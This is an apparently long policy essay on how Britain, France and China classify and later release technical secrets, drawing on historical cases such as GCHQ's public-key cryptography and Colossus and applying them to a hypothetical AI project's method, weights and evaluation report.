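The UK's AI Security Institute probably gets most of its confidential information from companies. Its evaluation policy dates from February 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute (2024). It keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and aims to publish only a selection of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It has since said that it cannot release everything because the results often contain sensitive material. The policy does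 not commit it to reviewing unpublished results after any particular time.

The published agreements with developers contain even less about confidentiality. DSIT, the Institute's parent department, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which promises the Institute priority technical access to the company's frontier models and runs for 36 months. Its only terms on handling information concern data protection. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has no confidentiality clause. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* envisages a new programme for sharing technical information. All three are voluntary and not legally binding, but they leave room for binding agreements.

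Any enforceable confidentiality terms must therefore be in contracts that neither side has published. Such terms almost certainly exist, because the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute's experts non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell how long the terms last, whether they end when a model goes on sale, or whether a company can object to a report before publication.

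A company's confidentiality is separate from a government's secrecy, even when both cover the same page. The company can waive its own protection immediately, without consulting any government, unless some other rule restrains it. If the Institute broke its promise of confidentiality, the company could sue for damages or ask a court to stop publication. English judges can excuse a breach of confidence in the public interest, but the Official Secrets Act has no such defence. A company cannot release an American government finding about its model, and the American government's consent does not free the Institute from its contract with the company.

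The Institute also depends on continued goodwill, because it has no legal power to demand a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the Institute until American agencies had tested them, according to Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*), citing *Politico*. Reuters reported that the aim was to secure American systems first (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

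The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the *Telegraph*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, and it happened without anyone having to classify anything. A British official who wanted to publish an American finding without consent would have to consider that Britain might lose intelligence as well as early access to models.

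### One American finding in a British report

Classified American findings about AI models are likely to become more common. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, a US–UK agreement, provides for a partnership between the Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. No shared classified finding is publicly known, so the following case is hypothetical.

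Suppose that in 2027 the Institute writes a 40-page report on an American model. Nearly all of it describes the Institute's own tests, but one paragraph cites an NSA finding, passed on by GCHQ, that the model can take over a certain type of industrial controller unaided. Officials mark the whole report SECRET because of that paragraph. A year later, ministers want to publish the report.

| Part of the report | Who must agree to publication | What stands in the way |
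|---|---|---|
| The Institute's own test results | British officials, and the developer if the contract requires it | British classification, perhaps a contract |
| Unpublished details of the safeguards | The developer | A contract or a duty of confidence |
| The NSA result | The American government | The sharing terms and the 1989 Act |
| A risk rating based on all of these | Potentially all three | Whichever restriction ends last |

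Officials could cut the paragraph, which works if nothing else depends on it. But if the summary rates the danger as severe and the published tests support only a moderate rating, a careful reader will guess that something is missing and roughly what it is. Officials could also ask Washington for permission to publish the paragraph, and Washington might refuse or approve vaguer wording. American agencies sometimes prepare a less sensitive version of a report for wider sharing, and asking for one at the start would be much easier than negotiating over a finished text.

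The Institute could also run its own test on the same type of controller. British officials could then declassify the British result, subject to the developer's contract. The Americans might object that the testers knew where to look only because of the NSA, and sharing terms often limit how a partner uses information as well as who sees it. Still, repeating the test is probably the best solution if the Institute still has access to the model.

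If officials do nothing, the report becomes due for transfer to The National Archives at the end of 2047. The department could ask to retain it, and the exemption for international relations has no end date. A US executive order of 2009 set 25 years as the normal limit for classifying records of lasting value, with exceptions. For the NSA result, that limit would fall at the end of 2052. US declassification would not change the British marking, so somebody in the department would have to notice and act.

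Because the finding came through GCHQ, section 17 of the 2013 Act would automatically bar a *Norwich Pharmacal* order for it or for any conclusion derived partly from it. If the finding had come directly from the American testing centre, with no connection to an intelligence service, a minister would need to sign a certificate to bar the order.

Another state's secrets are harder to separate from model weights than from a report. In December 2023 the defence ministers of Australia, Britain and the United States announced that their maritime patrol aircraft would use common AI algorithms to process sonar data from all three countries. If the company trained its submarine-recognition model on British and American recordings, officials could not black out the American part of the weights. They would need American consent to release the weights, or they could retrain the model without the American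 recordings, which would probably make it perform worse. British officials might argue that nobody could recover a recording from the weights, but the Americans would decide whether to accept that argument.

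## How long past technical secrets took to come out

No government is due to open a file on a modern AI model yet, so evidence on how technical secrets come out has to be drawn from older work. Britain took about 28 years to acknowledge that it had invented a method of encryption and 55 years to release the main report on a codebreaking machine, although outsiders had arrived at similar ideas long before these disclosures. France opened papers on its Pacific nuclear tests after lawsuits and campaigns. Britain and China have also closed files that had been open to the public for years.

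### Public-key cryptography

Secret messages used to need a shared key, which somebody had to deliver safely to both ends. With public-key cryptography, nobody has to deliver a secret key. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key private to decrypt it. The technique now protects most payments and logins on the internet.

James Ellis, a cryptographer at GCHQ, thought of public-key encryption in the late 1960s. He recounts in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he had read a wartime Bell Telephone report on disguising phone calls. The person receiving the call added noise to the line and then subtracted it, which an eavesdropper could not do. Ellis saw that a recipient who took part in the encryption might not need to share a secret key with the sender. His report of January 1970 proved that this was possible in principle, but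 he had no practical way to do it.

In November 1973, Clifford Cocks, a GCHQ mathematician, found a way to encrypt messages without the sender and recipient first sharing a secret key. The recipient picks two large prime numbers and sends out only their product, N. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N and sends back the remainder after dividing by N. Anyone who knows the two primes can reverse this, but anyone else would first have to factor N, which takes impractically long if N is large enough. Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson then found a simple way for two people to agree on a key over an open line, but he didn't write it up until August 1976, long after he had thought of it.

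In June 1976 two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, suggested public-key cryptography at a conference, and in November they published the same key agreement method as Williamson's. They did not know of the British work, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie*. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described what became the RSA algorithm. Cocks's method is a special case of RSA, and Ellis calls the differences superficial. Open research therefore caught up with Ellis in about six years and with Cocks in less than three and a half.

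GCHQ kept quiet for another two decades. In December 1997 it put online the first of six internal papers written between 1970 and 1987, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. The cryptographer Matt Blaze told a mailing list about Ellis's account on 16 December (Blaze, 1997, *secret history of the development of PK crypto*). GCHQ had kept Ellis's work secret for almost 28 years, although the idea had been available in a journal for the last 21.

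Ellis wrote that his profession reveals secrets only when "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". By that test, the method was ready for release in 1977. GCHQ may have thought it still had something to protect, such as which British systems used the method. Ellis avoided mentioning specific applications or any technique that was not already public, so cryptographers learned some history from the release but no new mathematics.

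In 2016 GCHQ's director published two of James Ellis's 1970 papers on public key cryptography to accompany a speech at MIT, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*. One of them may already have appeared in the series that began in 1997, but the full set of original papers on the idea may have taken 46 years to come out.

#### What the secrecy cost

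Ellis and his colleagues lost most of the credit. Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel, but the method is known by American names, and the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, went to the MIT team for 2002 and to Diffie and Hellman for 2015. Ellis died in November 1997, a few weeks before the announcement. Secrecy had confused the credit even inside GCHQ, where Ellis found that people often attributed Williamson's method to him because he had described it so often.

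It is harder to judge how much the secrecy held back later work. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998), Schneier argued that the British had missed two of the technique's most important uses, key management and digital signatures, because military users did not have the problems of ordinary businesses. He is probably right about signatures, which Ellis's history does not mention. He is less convincing on keys, since Ellis writes that the story began with the armed forces' trouble handling huge quantities of key material. The public got the technique perhaps three to six years late, though few people outside governments could have used it in the early 1970s. GCHQ missed out on the criticism and ideas of a much larger group of researchers.

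### Colossus

Colossus was an electronic machine that helped British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read messages between senior German commanders. The Germans encrypted them with a teleprinter cipher the British called Tunny. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, led its construction in 1943 and drove the first machine to Bletchley in January 1944, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. Ten were running by the end of the war. The government then had most of them dismantled, and Flowers burned his drawings on orders.

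Three of the codebreakers, Jack Good, Donald Michie and Geoffrey Timms, wrote *The general report on Tunny* in 1945. It explains how the cipher worked, how the British broke it and what Colossus did. GCHQ released it to the Public Record Office, now The National Archives, in 2000, 55 years after it was written. The Independent reported that it was 500 pages long and appeared 57 years after engineers first showed a prototype of the machinery. Under the 30-year rule for ordinary government papers, it would have opened in 1976.

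In February 1946 the University of Pennsylvania showed the press ENIAC, an electronic computer that its engineers had designed without knowing of Colossus. ENIAC did not break ciphers and could do a much wider range of calculations than Colossus, but it made public the main engineering lesson of Colossus, that a machine with thousands of valves could work reliably. The British government still waited almost 30 years to admit that Colossus existed.

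Brian Randell, a computer scientist and historian at Newcastle University, prompted the first disclosure. He had been looking for the wartime decryption machine for years when officials invited him to the Cabinet Office in July 1975 and showed him photographs they were about to release. They also let him interview the builders and publish what he learned, provided that the government cleared his drafts first, according to Computer Weekly's *One man's mission to uncover a WWII decryption machine*. Officials disclosed the hardware but kept the codebreaking methods secret, perhaps because they thought the methods were still useful against other ciphers.

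GCHQ published new images of Colossus in January 2024, for the machine's 80th anniversary, but The Record reported that much of the material about it in The National Archives was still classified.

#### Lost credit and lost drawings

For about 30 years, histories of computing started with ENIAC. Ward's *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus* (2013), a BBC account of the search for Colossus, describes how disclosure finally drew attention to the people who built it, many of them already old. By a well-known account, the Bank of England refused Flowers a loan for a similar machine because it doubted that one could work, and he was not free to say that he had already built several.

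Some follow-on work continued. Max Newman, who had run the section that used Colossus, moved to the University of Manchester, where a team ran one of the first modern computers in 1948. He knew that large electronic machines were reliable, and he could act on that without telling anyone how he knew.

The destroyed records were the most serious loss, because releasing the surviving files could not replace them. Randell had only people's memories to start from, with no diaries or paperwork. When the engineer Tony Sale began rebuilding a Colossus in the 1990s, he relied on photographs, fragments of circuit diagrams kept by engineers, and the recollections of survivors. The rebuilders needed the 1945 report to understand how operators had used the machine, according to *The Newmanry History* (Tony Sale's Codes and Ciphers, 2001), but did not get it until 2000.

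### The French nuclear tests in Polynesia

France carried out 193 nuclear tests in French Polynesia, beginning on 2 July 1966, according to France-Guyane's *60 ans après Aldébaran* (2026). The last was in 1996. Islanders and veterans wanted to know how much radiation they had received, partly to support claims for compensation. Outside researchers could rediscover very little of this information, because nobody can repeat a measurement taken on an atoll in 1966.

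Two associations of nuclear test victims asked for documents in 2004 and were refused. In October 2010 a Paris court ordered the defence minister to consult the commission on defence secrecy before deciding again, and the Conseil d'État upheld the order in February 2012. The commission recommended releasing 2,118 of 2,168 pages, according to its president's sworn testimony in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 5* (2025). The other 50 pages might have helped somebody build a weapon. The ministry released 233 documents in 2013, nine years after the request and 47 years after the first test.

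ICAN France's *Essais nucléaires : mettre fin à la double peine frappant les archives* objected that these documents were a small part of the files and that some had blank pages. Sébastien Philippe, a nuclear weapons specialist at Princeton, and the journalist Tomas Statius were still able to use more than 2,000 of the pages to recheck official claims, according to an extract on the bookseller Lavoisier's site. Their book, published in March 2021, argued that the state had underestimated the islanders' exposure. Four months later, ministers met a Polynesian delegation in Paris and promised to open everything except information that could spread nuclear weapons. The book probably helped, though Polynesian leaders had wanted the files opened for much longer.

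#### What the review opened

A commission that included two Polynesian representatives began work in October 2021. The defence archives checked 840 boxes one document at a time, and their director gave the results to the Assemblée nationale in January 2025:

- 398 boxes, holding about 98,000 documents, were open to any reader
- 442 boxes were available only to readers with individual permission
- 194 documents from all the boxes were closed permanently because they could help somebody make or locate a weapon

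Archivists removed the 194 documents so that readers could see the rest of each box, a step the director called unusual. Officials found that dose records were not weapons information, so these papers, which mattered most to victims, could be opened unless they also contained technical details.

Seven researchers also requested individual permission to see 199 of the restricted boxes, and the ministry allowed access to all or part of 198. By the end of 2024 it had also declassified 94 per cent of the classified documents concerned. The National Archives in Paris, which hold fewer classified papers on the tests, asked for the declassification of 44 documents. The issuing authorities had agreed to two and refused 19, with most of the others still undecided. The sample is small and may include unusually sensitive papers, but it suggests that results depend heavily on which office decides.

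The review also leaves out many of the most technical records. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, designed the bombs. It keeps its own archives and has never sent any to the National Archives. In 2024 the armed forces minister told the Polynesian deputy Tematai Le Gayic that the papers of the CEA's weapons division were mostly technical and so less often suitable for declassification. The defence procurement agency had declassified 109 documents in 2023 and 2024.

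Some of the papers were already due to open. Those from the first five years of testing had passed the 50-year limit by late 2021, and the law of July 2021 had just removed the need to declassify them one by one. The commission's main contribution was to make officials read the files, which the archives did in under three years without extra staff. It also allowed an unusual check on the permanent closures, because one of the two Polynesian representatives, Yvette Tommasini, accepted a security clearance and could read every document, including those that will never open. The other declined to fill in the clearance form.

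Victims of nuclear tests still need these records. On 1 December 2026 the French parliament adopted a law to improve their compensation, after the government tried and failed to rewrite it, according to LCP's *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026).

### British nuclear files withdrawn in 2018

In December 2018 researchers at Kew found that they could no longer order thousands of files on Britain's nuclear weapons and atomic energy programmes. The files dated from 1939 to the 1980s (South China Morning Post, *Access denied*). Nobody had warned them, although the Ministry of Defence had asked The National Archives to suspend access to the weapons establishment's records in July and to the atomic energy records in November (The National Archives, *Records of the AB and ES series placed access under review*).

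Ministers described the withdrawal as a security review of nuclear information by the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority and the defence ministry (CND's *Deidre Brock MP raises questions on Britain’s nuclear weapons archive files*). In 2024 the defence minister Andrew Murrison attributed it to "emerging national security considerations" (Murrison, 2024, *Nuclear Test Veterans*), but did not say what they were. Veterans of the British tests had suspected that the withdrawal was connected to them, which he denied. The National Archives has confirmed that a department may recall its own records under the 1958 Act without giving a reason.

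About 74,000 files were under review, including papers on ordinary Scottish power stations such as Hunterston (The Sunday Post's *Nothing to see here as Scots nuclear files are put under wraps*). One file that opened in October 2015 was removed from public view in January 2019, just over three years later (The National Archives).

The series on the making of the first British bomb has 1,751 records, and the ministry was already keeping 1,003 of them, according to The National Archives' *List of Closed ES Records at TNA* (2024). Almost all of the 648 listed as being at Kew had been fully open. Newspapers reported the loss of more than 1,700 files, but that figure probably came from the catalogue and overstated what readers had lost.

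Officials started with series unlikely to contain anything sensitive, then used original markings, dates and titles to pick out files that needed a close reading. The Ministry of Defence's *Review of nuclear archive records* (2021) also said the ministry would assess freedom-of-information requests for withdrawn files under the rule on burdensome requests, so readers lost much of their usual means of obtaining them.

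Most files came back fairly soon. About 67,000 had been cleared for return by November 2021 (Ministry of Defence, *Review of nuclear archive records*, 2021), and more than 70,000 by October 2025 (Ministry of Defence, *Review of nuclear archive records*, 2025). Reading the last 9,000 or so closely took far longer, and nearly 3,800 were still unavailable almost seven years after the withdrawal. In 2024 the culture secretary had not discussed formal approval for keeping them, because the ministry would decide on that only after the review (Parallel Parliament).

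The ministry was releasing other nuclear papers during the same period. By December 2025, The National Archives listed more than 4,700 of the over 28,000 records in a weapons establishment database about the British tests (Parallel Parliament's *AWE* (2025)). Readers still had the copies and notes they had already made, so the withdrawal mainly affected historians who had not yet seen the papers at Kew or who wanted to check someone else's citations.

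### The Chinese Foreign Ministry Archive

China's best-documented reversal concerns diplomatic papers, not technical ones, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. But it shows that an archive can close without any published decision.

China's Foreign Ministry opened its archive to researchers in 2004, after officials had declassified 30 per cent of the first batch of files. By 2008, researchers could read about 80,000 documents from 1949 to 1965. An official told China Daily (2008) that as much as 70 per cent of the latest batch had been declassified, about the same share as in Russia and the United States. He promised to work on the files from 1965 to 1977 over the next three years.

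China's Foreign Ministry Archive shut abruptly in 2012. It reopened in 2013 with about 90 per cent of its documents gone, and closed again in 2014, according to the Wilson Center's *China’s Foreign Ministry Archive*. That account is by a historian who visited in July 2017, after another reopening. He found fewer documents than a colleague had counted in 2013, and none from after 1965. He was almost the only reader, and an archivist questioned him when he searched for a word outside his stated topic. CLIR's *The Chinese Archive* (2023) reports that only approved individuals could enter.

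These accounts leave unclear whether officials made the documents state secrets again or simply stopped showing them. The Wilson Center's historian writes that officials "reclassified" the papers, while Boehler, in *China’s diplomats curtail access their historic archives*, reported in 2013 that the ministry had restricted access. A reader at the archive could not tell which had happened, and neither would have been easy to challenge.

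The reasons for the closure are also uncertain. ASAA's *Navigating China's archives* (2016) gives two explanations. The closure may have been part of a wider tightening of archives after Xi Jinping became leader, or officials may have been reacting to a Japanese journalist who reportedly found a 1950s document describing the disputed Senkaku/Diaoyu islands as Japanese. The second would explain why the closure was sudden, but not the years of restriction that followed or the tighter access at other archives.

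Some of the closed archive's contents survive abroad because researchers had copied them. The Wilson Center's *Chinese Foreign Policy Database* publishes translations that include this material, but the selection depends on what a few historians happened to copy before 2012.

### Whether rediscovery brought release sooner

In both British codebreaking cases, official release came long after others had rediscovered the work. GCHQ waited 21 years after Diffie and Hellman published before it released its own work, and the government waited 29 years after ENIAC became public before it released even photographs of Colossus. Once a method is public, the remaining secret is that the state had it first, and officials can find reasons to protect that for decades.

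A change of attitude at GCHQ in the 1990s explains the release dates of public-key cryptography and the Tunny report better than rediscovery does. The two came out less than three years apart, in 1997 and 2000, although the work dated from different generations. Parliament had put the agency on a statutory footing in 1994, and it had begun to talk more openly about its past. Rediscovery may still have helped, since public-key cryptography came out after 28 years and the Tunny report after 55.

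Persistent outsiders seem to have mattered more. Randell's enquiries preceded the release of the Colossus photographs, and victims' associations sued for the French test papers. Randell and the associations knew roughly what they were looking for, but nobody outside government could have asked for Ellis's report in 1975 because they didn't know it existed.

These cases cannot give a reliable average for how long technical secrets take to come out. Historians know about them only because the secrets came out, so the longest intervals, including those of secrets that are still closed, are missing. Dull technical files that opened on time are missing too, because few people write about them. The cases also come mostly from intelligence and nuclear weapons, the subjects that governments guard most closely. A civilian institute's report on an AI model would probably open sooner than GCHQ's papers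 did, but these cases give little indication of how much sooner.

| Case | Date of the work | Independent rediscovery | Official release | Years from work to release | Closed again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis's idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | 1976 | December 1997 | 28 | No |
| Cocks's practical method | November 1973 | April 1977 | December 1997 | 24 | No |
| Colossus, the machine | 1943 | 1946, in part (ENIAC) | 1975, photographs | 32 | No |
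| The report on Tunny and Colossus | 1945 | None of the whole | 2000 | 55 | No |
| French tests in Polynesia | 1966 to 1996 | Not possible for most records | 2013, then from 2021 | 47 and 55, from the first test | No |
| British nuclear files | 1939 to the 1980s | Does not apply | Various dates | Varies by file | 2018; about 95 per cent back by October 2025 |
| Chinese diplomatic files | 1949 to 1965 | Does not apply | 2004 to 2008 | 43 to 55 | 2012 to 2013; about 90 per cent |

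## One AI project followed through the three systems

Suppose a state laboratory in each country completes the same AI project, and officials classify its three files on 30 June 2027. The first describes a training method that halves the computing power needed to build a model. The second holds the weights of a model built that way. The third is a report evaluating how much the model helped testers with hacking and biology. One page of the report shows that the testers had only a week, and an appendix contains the model's working instructions for a dangerous pathogen.

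The example leaves out complications that would usually delay release. The government pays for everything and its own employees do the work, so the files are public records in Britain and public archives in France. No foreign state or company supplied anything, so nobody else has to consent to release. The model is not part of a weapon or an intelligence system, and nobody adds papers to the files later. Officials classify the project at the middle of three levels in Britain (SECRET) and China (secret), and at the lower of two in France (Secret). In France and China they choose the longest ordinary term. The dates are based on published rules, but how those rules apply to weights and training methods is inferred, because no government is known to have applied them to either.

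### The dates

| | United Kingdom | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy ends | No fixed date | 30 June 2077 at the latest | 30 June 2047 |
| Public can read the files | By the end of 2047, if officials select them, lift the SECRET status and claim no exemption | 30 June 2077 | 30 June 2052, in a state archive |
| At another level | TOP SECRET: the same | Très Secret: the same | Confidential: secrecy ends in 2037. Top secret: 2057 |
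| If officials do nothing | The files stay SECRET and the department breaks the law | Secrecy lapses and the files open, except the appendix | Secrecy lapses, but an archive must still open the files |

In Britain, 2047 is the deadline for deciding whether each file is still SECRET, because The National Archives' *Retention* (2016) tells departments not to transfer SECRET records, even as closed files.

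A French author can write an earlier end date on the document. In China, lowering the level would end the secrecy ten years sooner, but it would not change the date on which archives normally have to open the files. A confidential report would lose its secrecy in 2037 and could then stay closed in an archive for another 15 years, although the laboratory could publish it during that time.

### If the government wants release

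If ministers decide in mid-2028 to publish as much of the project as they safely can, none of the general periods prevents it. British officials can re-mark the papers OFFICIAL, check them and put them online. In France the authority that classified the files can declassify them, and the ministry can agree to open them early. A Chinese laboratory can declassify at its first yearly review, due by June 2028, or at any other time if publication would do no harm. It then has to review the files item by item before publishing them.

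The work would probably take months in each country, mostly spent reading. The appendix would cause the least delay if the testers had kept it as a separate document. French law permanently forbids its release, while British and Chinese officials could decide for themselves and would almost certainly withhold it.

Publishing weights also requires officials to be sure that the model is safe in anyone's hands. In China, the laboratory might have to apply for an export licence as well if the controls proposed in October 2026 take effect, because declassification would not take the model off the export list.

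Governments can choose to be this open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

### If the government does not want release

A reluctant British department can apply in 2047 to keep the files for up to ten years, and again in 2057 and 2067. By the time the French files open, the department would be making its fourth application. Government policy requires it to consider at least every ten years whether release would cause actual damage, but the department makes that assessment itself. The Advisory Council can question an application but usually accepts it in the end.

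The department might also avoid the Council by relying on the blanket approval for national security records. The current version, the *Instrument for the Retention of Public Records* (2012), expires on 31 December 2031. Ministers would have to renew it to cover files due in 2047, and they probably will.

If the department lowers the files to OFFICIAL, it can still ask for them to be closed at Kew. Closures usually continue for ten years at a time. Under The National Archives' *Principles for determining the access status of records on transfer*, archivists do not accept requests for permanent closure, though nothing prevents a long series of temporary closures.

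A Chinese laboratory that chose the full 20-year term in 2027 would need the central body for its field to approve any extension. If that body approved two more 20-year terms, the work would stay secret until 2087, ten years longer than in France.

French officials have the longest ordinary term of secrecy but the least discretion to keep records secret after it ends. The extensions Parliament added in 2021 do not cover this project, so a court should order the method and the weights released after June 2077. A ministry could try to describe the model as an intelligence capability, which would be easier if the foreign intelligence service had started using it by then. Parliament could also change the law again.

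All of this assumes that the files still exist. A British department could decide during its first review, in about 2032, that the weights have no historical value. Under section 3(6) of the *Public Records Act 1958*, it must then destroy them or get the culture secretary's approval to dispose of them another way, such as giving them to a university, and it would not need to decide whether they were still dangerous.

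| Question | United Kingdom | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can lift the secrecy? | The officials who created the files | The authority that classified the files | The laboratory or its superior body |
| Does anything force it to end? | No. The 2047 deadline forces only a decision | Yes, in June 2077 | Yes, in June 2047, unless officials extend it first |
| Which exceptions have no end date? | Repeated retention, and the exemptions for security, defence and foreign relations | Weapons, intelligence capabilities, sites and deterrence while in use or of value. Mass-destruction weapons information never opens | Repeated extensions, "long-term" entries in the scope lists, and work secrets |
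| Can an outsider challenge it? | Yes, through the Information Commissioner and a tribunal | Yes, through CADA and the courts, but a minister decides on declassification | Hardly. Courts check the paperwork |
| Does lifting it restore openness? | Only if officials kept the file and claim no exemption | Mostly, for papers that survive | Only after a further review, and officials control publication |

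### How quickly the method and the weights age

Models with published weights catch up with closed ones in months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's combined test score from the firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true gap is probably longer.

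Other measures give similar results. *Open-weight models*, a collection by the research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months and the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten in its earlier tests.

If the laboratory's model equalled the best public models of June 2027, an open model would match it around October at the average lag of four months, and by early 2028 at the slowest of these rates. Both dates come before China's first yearly review. The shortest ordinary term in the comparison, ten years at China's confidential level, is 30 times the average lag.

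These figures come from a period when companies have mostly been free to publish. If several governments began to classify AI work, fewer methods would circulate and open models might fall further behind. But the lag would have to grow enormously to approach ten years.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score is also falling, by about 13-fold a year, which halves it in a little over three months. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 66 per cent a quarter, and the decline slows to 32 per cent a quarter two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year, which would still halve costs within about five months.

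A method that halves costs may therefore be worth only a few months of ordinary progress. This comparison is rough because both estimates concern the price of using models, while the laboratory's method saves computing power in training them.

The method could still be useful for longer than the model. If it also halved the computing power needed for the much larger models of 2032, it would save more money then than in 2027. The lag figures do not rule this out, because they measure how long it took somebody to match a model's score, not to find its method. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. So weights can spread quickly while some of the know-how behind them stays private.

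The method would keep its value until 2047, however, only if every other laboratory missed both it and anything better for 20 years. Open research caught up with GCHQ's practical encryption method in less than three and a half years, when far fewer people were working on the problem. By the time any of the three systems requires release, the method will most likely interest mainly historians.

### Why the evaluation report keeps its importance

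Most of the report would remain valuable even if no one still used the model. It shows what officials knew about the pathogen result in June 2027, how little time they gave the testers, and who saw the findings before ministers decided what to do with the model. If a similar model caused deaths in 2035, investigators would have more reason to want these pages than in 2027. Similarly, French nuclear test victims were still seeking radiation records half a century after the first explosion.

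The page about the week of testing would lose some of its value early. In 2027, members of parliament could use it to demand a longer test before the government deployed the model in hospitals or police work. In 2047, their successors could only criticise a decision already made.

Under each system, the same rules nevertheless determine when the report and the method can open. In Britain the page about the week of testing could open before the other pages, because the exemption for frank internal advice lapses at the end of 2047. In France the whole report would normally stay closed until 2077. In China the page about testing could become a work secret and stay closed indefinitely.

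Officials could avoid much of this by writing two documents in 2027, a classified one with the pathogen instructions and the methods for bypassing safeguards, and an unclassified one with everything else. All three systems allow this.

### Losses that release does not repair

A file can open on time and still be of little use, most predictably because the people who did the work are gone. Much of a training method is practical knowledge that nobody writes down, such as which settings made a run fail and which warnings the team learned to ignore. An engineer aged 35 in June 2027 would be 55 when the ordinary British and Chinese periods end and 85 when the French one does. The team would have broken up long before then, and its younger members would have built careers on work they could discuss.

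The weights could be lost even if nobody deliberately deletes them. The Digital Preservation Coalition, a membership body for archives and libraries, warned in 2025 that preserving digital materials takes people, organisations and resources. A classified model is harder to preserve, because only cleared staff may handle it and it probably sits on an isolated system. When the department replaces that system, somebody with clearance has to move the model and check that it still runs, possibly years after its last user has left.

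A surviving file of weights isn't enough either. The blogger metaarchivist, in *Algorithms, Archives, and the Layers We Usually Forget*, lists what else an archive needs:

- the definition of the model's architecture
- the training code and settings
- the software that prepares inputs and processes outputs
- the training data, or a good description of it
- the evaluation measures, risk assessments and test records

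Without the architecture and the software, the weights are a long list of numbers. Archivists have little established practice to follow, and a conference paper, *Challenges in data preservation for AI and ML systems*, describes this shortage and calls for joint standards. The evaluation report is the safest of the three items because an archive can print it.

Outside checking is harder to recover than any of the files. Other researchers normally find mistakes in published work within months by trying to repeat it, but nobody outside the laboratory could do that here. Suppose the report concludes that the model gave a novice no real help with hacking, but the testers had chosen tasks that were too hard for any novice. An outside reader in 2028 might have spotted the flaw and rerun the test. If the report is first released in 2047, a reader could still spot the flaw but would need the model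 to rerun the test. By then, officials might have relied on the wrong conclusion, for example when they approved the next model.

### Whether publication is harder to undo than secrecy

People who favour classification can reply that all these losses are smaller than the loss of control that follows publication, because a government can release a secret file later but cannot withdraw a published one. Mark and Scher add that governments usually regulate after a catastrophe, and they think this may be too late for AI that does not act as its makers intended.

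Their paper also describes a case in which secrecy worked. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues in the United States chose not to publish several papers, including one showing that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Publishing the American result might have corrected their error. The Americans could release the measurement later, once it no longer mattered to the war.

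The argument is strongest for the weights. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that this is easy because no one controls access. If the laboratory published in June 2027 and found a new dangerous ability in August, it could do nothing about the copies already downloaded. If it waited, it could still publish in September. Theft would remove the advantage of waiting, because the thief would have a permanent copy while the public had none.

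The advantage also shrinks as other models catch up. Once anyone can download an equally capable open model, publishing the laboratory's weights adds little danger. This might happen within a year for a model of ordinary ability. It would take longer if the laboratory had trained the model on dangerous data that nobody else had.

A published method is just as hard to withdraw, because people cannot be made to forget it. But secrecy preserves the government's choice only until somebody else publishes the same method, and nobody can predict when that will happen. The graphite case is less reassuring here because it depended on a rival's mistake at a time when only a few groups were making the measurement. Many AI laboratories are looking for cheaper ways to train models, and one group's mistake would not stop the others. A classified laboratory could also make the mistake itself, with nobody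 outside to correct it.

The report has to be divided. Secrecy is the more reversible choice for the pathogen instructions, because instructions that work today could still work in 2077. French law makes their secrecy permanent, which is more than this argument requires. The argument fails for the page about the week of testing. Publishing it would embarrass officials but wouldn't give anybody a dangerous ability, so the government would have no harm to undo later. Withholding the page would keep people from taking part in the decision about the model, and releasing it later could not reverse that.

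Where the argument holds, it supports a short secrecy term. Six months or a year would give officials time to test the weights, see whether other laboratories had found the method, and separate the dangerous pages from the rest. All three systems let an official set a term that short. Twenty years would add little protection for the method or the weights, and by then the laboratory might have lost the people and software that would make release worthwhile.
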